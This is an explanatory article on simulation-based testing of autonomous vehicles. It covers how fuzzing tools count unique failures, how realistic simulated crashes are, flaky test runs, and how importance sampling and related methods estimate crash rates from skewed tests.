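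Kim and colleagues instead looked for the cause of each failure. They replayed the recorded run and checked in turn whether the sensors had captured the scene correctly and whether the software had interpreted it correctly, found a feasible path and sent the right commands. This is close to counting failure regions, but it takes much more work. Li and colleagues also reviewed their crashes by hand, but grouped them by the cars' movements as well as by likely cause. One of their five types contains two different Apollo errors, so five may be an undercount.

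In *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Zhong, Kaiser and Ray automated the count of unique failures by comparing parameters. Their tool, AutoFuzz, trains a small neural network on earlier results to predict which scenarios will fail in a new way. By default, two failures of the same type are "unique" if at least 10% of their parameters differ. A numerical parameter, such as speed, counts as different if its values are at least half its range apart, while any change counts for other parameters, such as a car's colour.

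This definition prevents tiny changes to one scenario from counting as separate violations. But in a scenario with 26 parameters, only three have to differ, and they may have nothing to do with the failure. Suppose the software hits a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. If the colours of three parked cars were among the parameters, changing them would produce another "unique" violation, although one repair would prevent both.

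The thresholds also affect the total. Zhong and colleagues tried nine combinations of thresholds in one comparison, and AutoFuzz's count ranged from zero to 175. At the strictest settings, no tool found a violation different enough from earlier ones to count as new.

In four scenarios in CARLA, AutoFuzz found 10% to 39% more unique violations than the best of the other search methods. Each method had 1,200 runs, including those that collected its starting data, and Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison six times. They also tested Apollo 6.0 in the SVL simulator, on a left turn at traffic lights with an oncoming vehicle and a pedestrian. In 240 runs, AutoFuzz found 76 unique violations, compared with 51 for the next-best method and 16 for AV-FUZZER. Both experiments compared search methods with each other, and random sampling appears only in a separate experiment on the components of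 AutoFuzz.

AV-FUZZER's poor result is consistent with its success against random manoeuvres because the two studies count different things. Under Zhong and colleagues' definition, a tool that found five bugs once each would score five, while a tool that found one bug in 76 sufficiently different settings would score 76. Zhong and colleagues investigated two of the Apollo crashes and found different causes. In one, Apollo detected a pedestrian too late, and in the other it detected a truck in time but planned its speed badly. They do not say how many causes produced the 76.

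Another of their experiments suggests that many unique violations share a remedy. For each of four scenarios, they took 200 violations by a driving model that steers from camera images. They retrained the model with examples based on up to 100 of these and tested it on the other 100. It now passed between 75 and all 100 of them, depending on the scenario. If one round of retraining removes 100 "unique" failures, they were probably not 100 separate bugs. (The test used only scenarios that the model had previously failed, so it couldn't show whether retraining had caused new failures elsewhere.)

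Counts from different studies are even harder to compare because the tools look for different failures. In *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) look for obstacles that Apollo fails to detect, and contrast this with tools that look for crashes, broken traffic laws or errors in combining data from several sensors. A tool that checks for more kinds of misbehaviour can report more failures without being better at choosing tests. The same problem affects Kim and colleagues' claim that AV-FUZZER would miss 26 of their 34 bugs. They base the claim on AV-FUZZER's design and code, and do not report running it. AV-FUZZER varies only the movements of two other cars and checks only for collisions between vehicles.

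### What counts as random testing?

The random testers in these experiments chose their scenarios in different ways:

| Experiment | What the random tester did | Different failures, skewed versus random |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and Alexander | Ran every map that the generator produced | 7 versus 7 planted bugs |
| Li and colleagues | Gave the other cars random manoeuvres | 5 versus 1 type of crash |
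| Kim and colleagues | Changed a starting scenario without guidance | 3 bugs versus no count given |
| Giamattei and colleagues, original MORLOT | Changed the traffic and weather at random | Both broke 2 to 4 of the 6 requirements |
| *SafePlanner* | Ran random inputs | 10 versus 4 bugs |

*Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses another random tester, which picks a scenario from an existing collection and alters it at random. None of these random testers is described as drawing situations as often as they occur in recorded traffic, so none used the expected distribution. According to *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026), the user generally chooses the parameters for this kind of testing, and existing crash records don't directly inform the choice.

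In the cut-in example, drawing gaps evenly from 1 to 10 metres puts 44% of the tests under 5 metres, compared with 6% of the cut-ins recorded around Cologne. A bug that affects all of those narrow cut-ins would appear over seven times as often in the "random" tests as among the recorded cut-ins. The random cars in Li and colleagues' experiment could have any target speed from 0 to 41 m/s (almost 150 km/h), even on the city street.

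Random testers of this kind probably cause more failures per run than simulated ordinary traffic would. If so, AV-FUZZER would lead tests drawn from the expected distribution by even more crashes. Hawkins and Alexander's coverage tests may have been no better than random maps, and MORLOT no better than random changes, but all four methods could still find failures faster than ordinary driving.

Replacing the random tester with one based on traffic would give a fairer comparison between expected driving and a search for failures. The data for such a tester exist. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes DoFuzz, a search tool that builds scenarios from patterns and paths learned from real driving data. A comparison would need to draw scenarios from such data in proportion to how often they occur,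 give both methods the same budget and trace every failure to its cause.

### How often would these failures happen?

The published comparisons above report how many failures or bugs each method found, but not how often each bug would cause a failure in ordinary traffic. Without that rate, even a correct count of bugs is not enough to tell how much fixing them would improve safety.

The random program in Li and colleagues' experiment found only one type of crash, in which a car overtook Apollo, cut in close and slowed down. That type may still be important, because Li and colleagues point out that Pony.ai, a robotaxi developer, had reported a similar crash on a real road in California. But one crash doesn't show how often this type happens, and they say that two of their five types resemble reported accidents.

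Kim and colleagues provide some of the missing information, because they wanted to know how easily an attacker could exploit each bug. At the bottom of a slope steeper than 30 degrees (a gradient of about 58%), one bug made Autoware mistake the road for an obstacle. A car will hardly ever meet a slope that steep on a public road. The bug that made Autoware ignore traffic lights could cause a failure at any set of lights. Each bug adds one to the total of 34, but fixing the traffic-light bug would prevent far more failures.

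## Would a simulated failure happen on the road?

Some simulated failures would not happen on the road, or would not be the vehicle's fault if they did. The simulator may have got the physics or the sensor readings wrong, or the other road users may have behaved in ways real people rarely do. The crash may have been one that no driver could avoid. A vehicle may also fail in one run and pass when the tester repeats it with identical settings.

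### Crashes that nobody could avoid

A search that rewards every collision can produce simulated cars that attack the ego vehicle. *AuthSim* (2025) describes simulated cars that rear-end it when it hasn't braked suddenly, or deliberately hit its side while it is driving normally. Engineers can learn little about the driving software from such crashes.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, which should favour ordinary behaviour, but it has a similar weakness. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that it tended to return unavoidable crashes, and then more of the same kind. In one experiment, two cars approached a crossing with a pedestrian on each side. In all 25 failures the program returned, the first car stopped well short of the crossing and a pedestrian then came too close to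 it.

Corso and colleagues tried two changes to the reward. The first uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that assigns blame for a collision. The rules define a minimum safe distance lengthwise and another sideways. With the settings in the experiment, which assume no reaction delay, the lengthwise distance to a slower road user ahead is:

d = (v₁² − v₂²) / 2b

Here v₁ is the car's speed, v₂ is the other road user's speed in the same direction, and b is the braking the rules require, about 6.9 m/s². A car travelling at 40 km/h towards a pedestrian standing in its path therefore needs about 9 metres to stop.

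The situation becomes dangerous when both distances are too short, and what the car must do depends on which became too short last. If it was the lengthwise distance, the car must brake at a rate of at least b. If it was the sideways distance, the car only has to stop moving sideways. The car is therefore to blame if it fails to brake for somebody already in its path, but not if a pedestrian walks into it from the side.

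With the new reward, a collision counts as a failure only if the car broke the rules for more than a chosen share of the run. That share also replaces the distance between car and pedestrian as the guide for the search. (The published formula penalises runs in which the car broke the rules more often, which is presumably a misprint.)

Corso and colleagues sampled 1,000 runs with each version of the reward, using one car and one pedestrian. The car was blameless in most collisions under the original reward, but under the new one it broke the rules in every collision, usually for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor errors led the car to drive straight into a pedestrian.

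The second change deals with repetition. It gives the search a higher reward for a failure whose paths differ from those of earlier failures. The program divides each path into the same number of segments and averages the distances between the centres of matching segments. In the experiment with two cars, this produced more variety:

| What happened | Original reward | Reward for different paths |
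|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian came too close to the first car | 25 | 15 |
| The first car came too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| The second car came too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

Ten of the 25 failures now pointed to weaknesses in how the cars drove. The other 15 might have disappeared if Corso and colleagues had combined the two changes, but they left that for later work.

Filtering by blame can also discard useful failures. Under these rules, a car can only be at fault once a collision is imminent. A car that drove too fast past people waiting at the kerb could escape blame by braking hard when one stepped out, though a careful driver would have slowed earlier. Engineers may also want to know whether a car could have made an unavoidable crash less severe.

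### Road users who don't behave like people

The simplest simulated cars follow fixed paths whatever the ego vehicle does. If the ego vehicle slows down for a pedestrian, a car behind it on a fixed path will keep going and hit it. More elaborate simulated cars react to the ego vehicle, but *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) warns that both kinds need careful design to avoid failing a vehicle wrongly. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025), a review, lists sudden lane changes and disregard for traffic rules among the unrealistic behaviours in simulators. Real drivers do both, so the problem is partly how often simulated drivers do them and in what circumstances.

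One way to check a set of simulated crashes is to compare it with real ones. *Synthetic vs. Real*, by Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, takes its real crashes from reports that companies testing autonomous vehicles must file with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Of the 603 reports filed by June 2023, it uses the 282 that were readable and in which the vehicle was driving itself. Its 1,049 usable simulated collisions come from DeepScenario, a public collection in which Apollo drives around a map of San Francisco.

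The comparison covered five attributes that could be extracted from both sets: weather, lighting, road surface, road conditions (such as construction or potholes) and type of collision.

| Share of collisions | California reports | DeepScenario |
|---|---|---|
| In rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| In the dark with street lights | 32.6% | 49.6% |
| On a wet road | 6.0% | 49.2% |
| With unusual road conditions | 3.2% | 0% |
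| Rear-end | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| Side swipe | 17.4% | 34.6% |
| With a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |

DeepScenario's program used sun and rain equally often, and the collisions also split almost evenly, with 533 in sun and 516 in rain. This suggests that simulated rain made almost no difference to Apollo. Apollo may cope remarkably well with rain, but the simulated rain was probably too harmless, since DeepScenario's first author told Song and colleagues that the simulator's weather differed noticeably from real weather. Vehicles in the simulator could also fly into the air after a collision.

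The California figures aren't a neutral standard either. It rained on about 19% of days in San Francisco in 2023, but only 5% of reported collisions happened in rain. The companies may have tested less in bad weather, but Song and colleagues had no data on when the companies tested.

Song and colleagues also compared individual collisions by their attributes. After they removed duplicates, the simulated set had 24 combinations of attributes and the real set had 40. Of the 24 simulated combinations, 17 also occurred in the real set and the rest were close to real ones, so the researchers consider the two sets similar.

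This is weak evidence of realism because the categories are broad. Two rear-end collisions on a dry road in daylight can count as identical regardless of the cars' speeds or which car hit the other. The deliberate attacks that AuthSim describes could therefore pass as realistic.

A search for bugs is supposed to favour difficult conditions, so the difference in frequencies is acceptable there. It would be a serious fault in a crash-rate estimate unless the tester reweighted the results to correct for it.

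### From the simulator to a test track

The most direct check is to repeat simulated tests with a real vehicle. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) built a detailed copy of a California test site in the LGSVL simulator, then repeated simulated tests at the real site with a Lincoln car running Apollo 3.5. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates in the road and then walks on. The tests varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated.

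A run was unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. The researchers chose seven tests to repeat on the track, with a dummy as the pedestrian, and ran each of them several times:

| Result in the simulator | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe tests | 10 | 1 |
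| Safe, and unlike the unsafe tests | 5 | 0 |

Five of the eight failures predicted in simulation also occurred on the track (62.5%), and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs that were safe in simulation, 14 were safe on the track (93.3%). The search therefore found real failures, and eight people could study them in a day at the track instead of waiting for them to happen.

The percentages are very uncertain. Even if all the runs were independent, five out of eight would be compatible with a true share from about 24% to 91%. The high figure for safe runs is also less reassuring than it looks, because the simulator classed about 1,268 tests as safe. If 2% of these were unsafe on the track, the simulator would have missed about 25 hazards, more than the roughly 16 real failures among the 26 tests it classed as unsafe. The five safe runs in the last row of the table are too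 few to rule that out.

Some of the disagreement came from the track equipment, which couldn't start the dummy automatically, so somebody started it by hand after a countdown. In five runs of one test, the smallest distance between car and dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. To separate such errors from the simulator's own, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs five times each, using the dummy's actual movements. They measured the largest deviation between two runs on a scale where one metre or one second counts as 1. The simulated runs differed from the real ones by 5 to 11, and from each other by 1 to 4.

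The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator didn't model a slight uphill slope properly. Fremont and colleagues conclude that the simulator was good enough to find likely failures but not to guarantee how the real car would behave.

In four of the six unsafe track runs, Apollo planned badly, for example by switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the sixth, which ended in a collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second. The researchers identified these causes from the track recordings and don't say whether the simulated failures had the same causes.

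Newer experiments try to find out which part of a simulation makes its results differ from real driving. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small model car around indoor tracks in four set-ups. One was fully simulated and one fully real. In the third, the real car moved around the room but received only simulated sensor data. In the fourth, they inserted simulated obstacles into the real car's camera and depth images.

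The fourth set-up came closest to real driving and was the only one that reproduced the real failures. Differences in sensor input affected the car's behaviour more than differences in how it moved, so a developer with a limited budget might improve the simulated sensors first. However, results from a model car indoors may not apply to a full-sized car in traffic.

Few studies measure the whole chain from sensor data to crash. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulation and reality. Of these, 94% report some kind of measurement or validation, but only 61, about a quarter, combine different kinds of measure, such as the accuracy of the sensor data, the behaviour of the driving software, the movement of the vehicle and the safety of the outcome. A study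 that makes simulated camera images look more realistic may not show whether the vehicle passes and fails the same tests in simulation and in reality.

### Failures that don't repeat

Two simulation runs with identical starting conditions can end differently. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports significant variation between such runs in CARLA. Osikowicz and colleagues later found that about a third of driving scenarios in CARLA might give inconsistent results, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). For a different set-up, *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) puts the share of inconsistent tests much lower, at 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of a failure.

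Some of the variation comes from the simulator. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) mentions physics calculations, image rendering and programs that run at the same time. But the driving software can vary too. Fremont and colleagues describe their simulator as deterministic, so they attribute differences between repeated runs to Apollo or to its connection with the simulator. If Apollo's decisions depend on tiny differences in timing, the real car may have the same weakness, and an engineer who dismisses the failure as a simulator error will miss it.

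One passing repeat is not enough to dismiss a failure. If the vehicle fails in 20% of identical runs, a single repeat has an 80% chance of passing, and the tester needs 14 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing the failure again. A failure at that rate could still be serious on the road.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) suggests running the same test in more than one simulator, because results they agree on are probably more reliable. Keeping only those results should remove many errors peculiar to one simulator. But it could also remove real failures that only one simulator models well enough to show, and it won't help if they all make the same mistake. Disagreements are therefore worth investigating before discarding the test.

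### Checking a simulated failure rate

Even if individual failures don't match, a simulator might still produce the right number of them. Zhao and colleagues propose a test for this, which they call risk estimation fidelity. The tester estimates the failure rate per scenario twice, once from road data (θ̂ʳ) and once from simulation (θ̂ˢ). The simulator passes if:

Pr(|θ̂ˢ − θ̂ʳ| < ε) > 1 − α

The tester chooses ε, the largest acceptable difference, and α, the acceptable chance of exceeding it.

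In their invented example, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4%. It has 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios, or 2.25%. The tester wants 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than 2 percentage points. The observed difference is 1.15 points, but chance affects both estimates. The standard error of the difference combines the uncertainty in each:

√(0.034 × 0.966/500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775/2,000) ≈ 0.0088

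If the difference follows a bell curve centred on 1.15 points with a standard error of 0.88 points, the probability that it is under 2 points is about 0.83. That is less than 0.95, so the simulator fails.

The tester then doubles the number of simulated scenarios and finds 102 near misses in 4,000. This raises the probability to 0.91, partly because the simulated rate is now closer to the road rate. If the simulated rate had stayed at 2.25%, even unlimited simulation would have raised the probability only to about 0.85, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios. The tester then improves the simulator and gets 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios, or 2.9%. The probability is now just over 0.95, so the simulator passes.

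In the last step, the tester runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and finds 1,415 near misses. The 95% confidence interval for the simulated rate is narrow, from 2.7% to 3.0%, but it doesn't account for differences between the simulator and the road. The test allowed the simulated rate to differ from the road estimate by up to 2 percentage points. The 500 road scenarios alone are compatible with any rate from about 1.8% to 5.0%.

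The method works here because near misses are common. Zhao and colleagues warn that a small road sample will usually contain no rare failures, so a simulator that wrongly produces none will appear to match it. If the true failure rate is one in a million, 500 road scenarios have a 99.95% chance of containing no failures. By the rule for failure-free driving, the tester would need about 3 million road scenarios without a failure to show that the rate is no higher than one in a million, and simulation was supposed to make that much driving unnecessary.

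If a simulator fails the test, the tester has good reason to distrust the simulator or the road sample. Even if it passes, it still needs other support, such as evidence that its physical models are sound and that its developers worked carefully. Zhao and colleagues hope to combine such evidence with the test results using Bayesian statistics, but they haven't yet worked out how.

### What false alarms and missed hazards cost

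A simulator can match the overall failure rate and still be wrong about which scenarios fail. Suppose that 100 scenarios out of a million drawn from the expected distribution would fail on the road. The simulator detects 60 of them, misses 40 and adds 40 false alarms. Its estimate of 100 failures per million is correct because the two errors cancel out. But engineers who use the same runs to look for bugs will investigate 40 failures that would never happen on the road and may leave the causes of 40 real ones in the software.

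With the false alarms alone, the estimate would be 140 per million, which is 40% too high and might delay a vehicle that is safe enough. In bug-finding, the same false alarms mainly waste engineers' time, but an engineer could also change the software to avoid a danger that doesn't exist and make the vehicle brake for no reason in real traffic. Missed hazards do harm in both uses. If the simulator missed 40 failures and added none, the estimate would be 60 per million, so the vehicle would look safer than it is, and the bugs behind those failures might remain.

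Unavoidable crashes also count differently in the two uses. An engineer looking for bugs may want to ignore a crash that another driver caused. An estimate of how many crashes the fleet will have should include that crash if real drivers cause it as often as the simulated ones do.

Zhao and colleagues consider missed hazards far worse than false alarms, so they suggest that a future version of their test could be more tolerant of false alarms. A cautious simulator would then pass more easily, but the change wouldn't have helped the first simulator in their example, which reported too few near misses.

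False alarms are also easier to find than missed hazards, because the tester has a list of simulated failures to repeat in another simulator or on a track. A missed hazard looks like any other test the vehicle passed in simulation. Fremont and colleagues found a missed hazard only because they spent 15 of their 23 track runs on tests that had been safe in the simulator.

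## Can skewed tests still yield a crash rate?

Skewed tests produce more failures than normal driving would, but a tester can correct for this by weighting each failure. The weight is the scenario's probability under the expected driving distribution divided by its probability under the distribution the tester drew from. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x under the expected distribution and s(x) its probability under the skewed one. I(x) is 1 if the vehicle fails in that scenario and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

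failure rate = Σ p(x) I(x) = Σ s(x) × [p(x)/s(x)] × I(x)

The first sum is the average of I(x) over tests drawn from the expected distribution. The second multiplies and divides by s(x), which turns the same number into an average over skewed tests. To estimate this number, the tester runs n skewed tests, gives each failure the weight p(x)/s(x), adds up the weights and divides by n.

In the recordings from Cologne, 8 of 136 cut-ins began with less than 5 metres between the cars, and the bug-finding distribution raised that share to half. If the distribution changed nothing else, a narrow cut-in has a weight of 0.059/0.5, or about 0.118, and a wide one has a weight of about 1.88. Suppose the vehicle fails in every narrow cut-in and in no wide one. A thousand skewed tests then produce about 500 failures, and 500 × 0.118/1,000 gives the correct rate of 0.059. A failure at a wide gap would count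 16 times as much as one at a narrow gap, because the skewed tests underrepresent wide gaps and overrepresent narrow ones.

Skewed tests reduce the number of runs needed. To be 80% confident of coming within 20% of the true failure rate q, a tester who draws from the expected distribution needs about 41 × (1 − q)/q tests. In this example, that is 657 tests, compared with 41 skewed tests. For a failure rate of one in a million, the tester would need about 41 million tests from the expected distribution.

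The ideal skewed distribution would contain only failures, in the same proportions as on the road. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so a single test would give the exact answer. Building this distribution requires already knowing the failure rate, but a program can approximate it in rounds using the cross-entropy method. In each round, the program simulates some scenarios and shifts the distribution towards those that failed.

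In his 2016 post for Foretellix, Hollander wrote that he knew of no automatic way to convert a bug's frequency in skewed tests into its frequency on the road. If the tests contain ten times as many sharp turns as real driving, he considered it "hopelessly naïve" to divide the number of failures by ten, because the effects mostly don't scale that way. Importance sampling avoids this mistake by weighting each complete scenario separately, but the tester has to know s(x), the probability of generating the scenario, for every test. A scenario program in SCENIC can provide that probability, but a search like AV-FUZZER can't because it keeps altering its latest near miss.

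### Counting crashes in lane changes

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to cut-ins. Ding Zhao, the first author, is not the Zhao who proposed the test of simulator fidelity. The data came from 98 cars in Ann Arbor, Michigan, which recorded 403,581 lane changes in front of them. In about 173,600 of these, the other car was slower, so the gap was closing. Each simulated cut-in has three variables: the other car's speed, the gap, and the time until the cars would collide if neither changed speed.

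The vehicle under test was a set of equations for adaptive cruise control and emergency braking, with the braking modelled on a 2011 Volvo. The researchers estimated how often it would crash, how often somebody in it would suffer at least a moderate injury, and how often it would come too close to the other car, which they call a conflict. They stopped when they were 80% confident of being within 20% of the rate:

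| Event | Ordinary driving needed | Skewed simulation needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 miles | 16.4 miles | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million miles | 4,020 miles | 11,700 |
| Injury | 47.0 million miles | 2,530 miles | 18,600 |

Most of the first speed-up came from leaving out the driving between lane changes, which averaged 7.6 miles. This made the estimate about 170 times faster, and a tester who simulated only cut-ins, in their expected proportions, would skip those miles too. Importance sampling made the estimate a further 16 times faster or so, because estimating the conflict rate took 364 skewed lane changes, compared with 5,900 drawn from the expected distribution.

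Both kinds of simulation converged on the same conflict rate, which is good evidence that the weighting worked. The best skew depended on the event being counted. For conflicts, the program mainly made the gaps smaller, while for crashes it left the gaps almost unchanged and shortened the time to collision. A distribution chosen for counting conflicts may therefore be a poor one for counting crashes.

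Weighting can only recover the crash rate that the traffic model implies, and simulating more lane changes would not show whether that model is right. Zhao and colleagues used an exponential curve to describe how urgent the cut-ins were, choosing it because it was simpler than a Pareto curve that fitted the recordings almost as well. The Pareto curve falls more slowly at the extremes, so it would make the most urgent cut-ins more common and probably give a higher crash rate.

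### Testing whole driving systems

Finding a good skew is fairly easy with three quantities. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) attempted it with almost 500 in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. They simulated a 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California with five other cars, driven by a neural network that had learned from videos of traffic there. The skewed distribution could change the cars' positions, directions and speeds, as well as 404 numbers inside that network. The researchers tested two neural-network drivers, one that relied on laser scans and one that also used a camera.

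The skewed tests produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous situations as ordinary ones. The program had learned to box in the ego vehicle and to make the cars behind it drive about 20% faster. The gain was small partly because O'Kelly and colleagues limited how far the distribution could move. With so many quantities, the weights can become unstable, and large changes to the network could have produced simulated drivers that no longer behaved like people.

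Two of these researchers then used a different method to test OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that Comma AI sells for ordinary cars. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) describe their study as the first independent evaluation of a complete commercial system. They ran OpenPilot in CARLA, again with five other cars on a motorway, and varied the weather as well as the traffic. Each run lasted at most ten seconds.

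Their method, adaptive multilevel splitting, reaches a rare failure through a series of more common events:

1. The program draws a set of scenarios from the expected distribution and runs them.
2. It ranks them by how close the cars came to a collision and discards the safest ones.
3. It replaces these with copies of the more dangerous scenarios, and changes the copies at random in a way that keeps them in their expected proportions within the dangerous group.
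4. It repeats the ranking and replacement until the remaining scenarios are failures.

If the program keeps the more dangerous half each round and reaches failures after 13 rounds, the failure rate is 0.5^13, or about 1 in 8,200. Each round takes few runs because the probability being estimated is one half. The researchers then trained another neural network on the failures they had found and used it to draw skewed tests for importance sampling.

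A run counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, which includes extremely near misses. About 1 run in 10,000 failed, which at about 20 metres per second is one failure every 2,000 kilometres (1,250 miles). Simulating expected driving would have taken about 100 times as many runs to give an equally precise estimate.

This is not a crash rate for cars that use OpenPilot. CARLA could not simulate radar, which most of those cars had, and the test left out the system that checks whether the driver is paying attention. Every run also began with other cars nearby.

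The failures fell into four groups, according to whether there was glare or heavy rain and whether the cars' speeds were similar or very different. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera. The perception software correctly assigned high uncertainty to the position of the car ahead, but the planning software used this uncertainty poorly and accelerated into the car. The researchers also ranked the failures by probability and found that a typical failure in rain was twice as likely as one in glare. An engineer who only wanted to find bugs could use that ranking to decide what to fix first.

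### Leaving most of the traffic alone

Longer drives make weighting harder. If the program changes the traffic at every time step, it has to multiply the weights of all the steps. Suppose each weight is either 0.9 or 1.1. After 100 steps, the product could range from about 0.00003 to 14,000, so a few runs with very large weights could determine the estimate.

In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) limit the weights by never letting the probability of an action fall below a fixed minimum. In a simple grid world, where a simulated agent failed about 4 times in 1,000, their method needed 552 runs, compared with about 19,300 for ordinary simulation. They also tested it in driving scenarios. The method works only if the tester can change how the simulated traffic behaves and knows the original probability of each action.

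Another solution is to change the traffic only at dangerous moments, so that all the other steps keep a weight of 1. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated cars to do this. Training on ordinary traffic would have run into a problem that two of the researchers, Liu and Feng, later described as the curse of rarity. The team therefore removed the long stretches in which everyone behaves responsibly. They kept the moments that demand action, such as a driver running a red light, according to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre.

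Feng and colleagues tested a real car running Autoware on motorway and city test tracks, using augmented reality to surround it with virtual traffic. They report that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving, "without loss of unbiasedness". Unbiasedness means that the average of many repeated estimates would equal the true crash rate under their traffic model.

Members of the same group have since used this approach in a proposed independent safety assessment. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested a newer version, Autoware.Universe, in simulation and at Mcity. The software had only 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for, and it crashed about three times every 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. The tests also revealed previously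 unknown unsafe situations.

At that crash rate, testers could manage without importance sampling. They would see 41 crashes in about 14,000 miles of simulated expected driving, which is enough to estimate the rate within 20%. For a vehicle as safe as the average human driver, the same precision would take about 14 million miles, so importance sampling would be much more valuable.

The traffic model had to be corrected first, because models of ordinary driving often get the frequency of crashes wrong. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), researchers gave each kind of human error a starting probability, used studies of real crashes to link errors with types of crash, and adjusted the probabilities until each type occurred about as often as in crash statistics. The calculation assumes that doubling an error doubles the crashes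 it causes. This is true only for small changes, so the researchers repeated the calculation in steps, which answers Hollander's complaint about scaling for this part of the work. But crash statistics mostly describe people driving near other people, and people may make different mistakes around an automated car.

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) identifies similar biases in how road users behave and how often situations occur in existing simulations of dangerous driving. Its generator looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated traffic.

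### A precise estimate of half the risk

Even with a perfect traffic model, importance sampling can give a crash rate that is much too low, with no sign that anything is wrong. Suppose the vehicle has two failure regions, each with a failure rate of one in a million. The skewed tests land in the first region 10% of the time and in the second almost never.

Each failure in the first region has a weight of 0.000001/0.1, or 1 in 100,000. After 10,000 tests the tester has seen about 1,000 failures, all from that region, and estimates a rate of one in a million. The standard error is about 3% of this estimate, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.94 to 1.06 in a million. The true rate is two in a million, twice the estimate and far outside the interval. A million tests would reduce the standard error to 0.3%, but the estimate would almost certainly still be about half the true rate.

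The method is still unbiased, meaning that its estimates would average to the true failure rate over many repetitions. Suppose each skewed test has a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting the second region, so that a failure there has a weight of 1,000. If 100,000 teams ran 10,000 tests each, about one team would hit the region and estimate a failure rate of 10%. The others would estimate one in a million. The average across all teams would be correct, but a developer who runs the tests only once would almost certainly get the lower estimate.

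An adaptive search can easily produce this situation, because it moves the distribution towards failures it has already seen. Some tests should therefore still come from the expected distribution. If a tenth of them do, no weight can exceed 10. But only 1,000 of 10,000 tests are then ordinary ones, and together they have a 0.1% chance of hitting the second region. To notice that half the failures were missing, the tester would need something like 10 million ordinary tests, which importance sampling was meant to avoid. Those tests should contain 20 failures, instead of the 10 predicted from the skewed tests.

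When failures are more common, this comparison is affordable. O'Kelly and colleagues ran 50,000 tests of each kind with the camera-based driver and counted how often the time to collision fell below four thresholds:

| Time to collision below | Skewed estimate per 100,000 runs | Ordinary estimate per 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 s | 5.9 ± 1.8 | 11.3 ± 4.6 |
| 0.23 s | 13.0 ± 2.9 | 20.6 ± 6.2 |
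| 0.24 s | 19.0 ± 3.1 | 43.2 ± 9.0 |
| 0.25 s | 45.2 ± 13.5 | 67.5 ± 11.3 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard errors. O'Kelly and colleagues consider the skewed estimates better calibrated, but all four are lower than the ordinary ones. In the third row, the difference is about 2.5 times its standard error, which would seldom happen by chance. The four rows come from the same runs, so they are not independent results. However, the other driver showed a similar gap at one threshold, where 1.3 million ordinary runs gave a rate of 133 ± 3 per 100,000 and the skewed runs gave 108 ± 10. The skewed tests may have missed some failures, and their standard errors could not reflect this.

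Norden and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their OpenPilot method. The number of samples limits how many kinds of failure the method can find, and its random changes must be large enough to move from one kind to another.

### Putting an upper limit on missed failures

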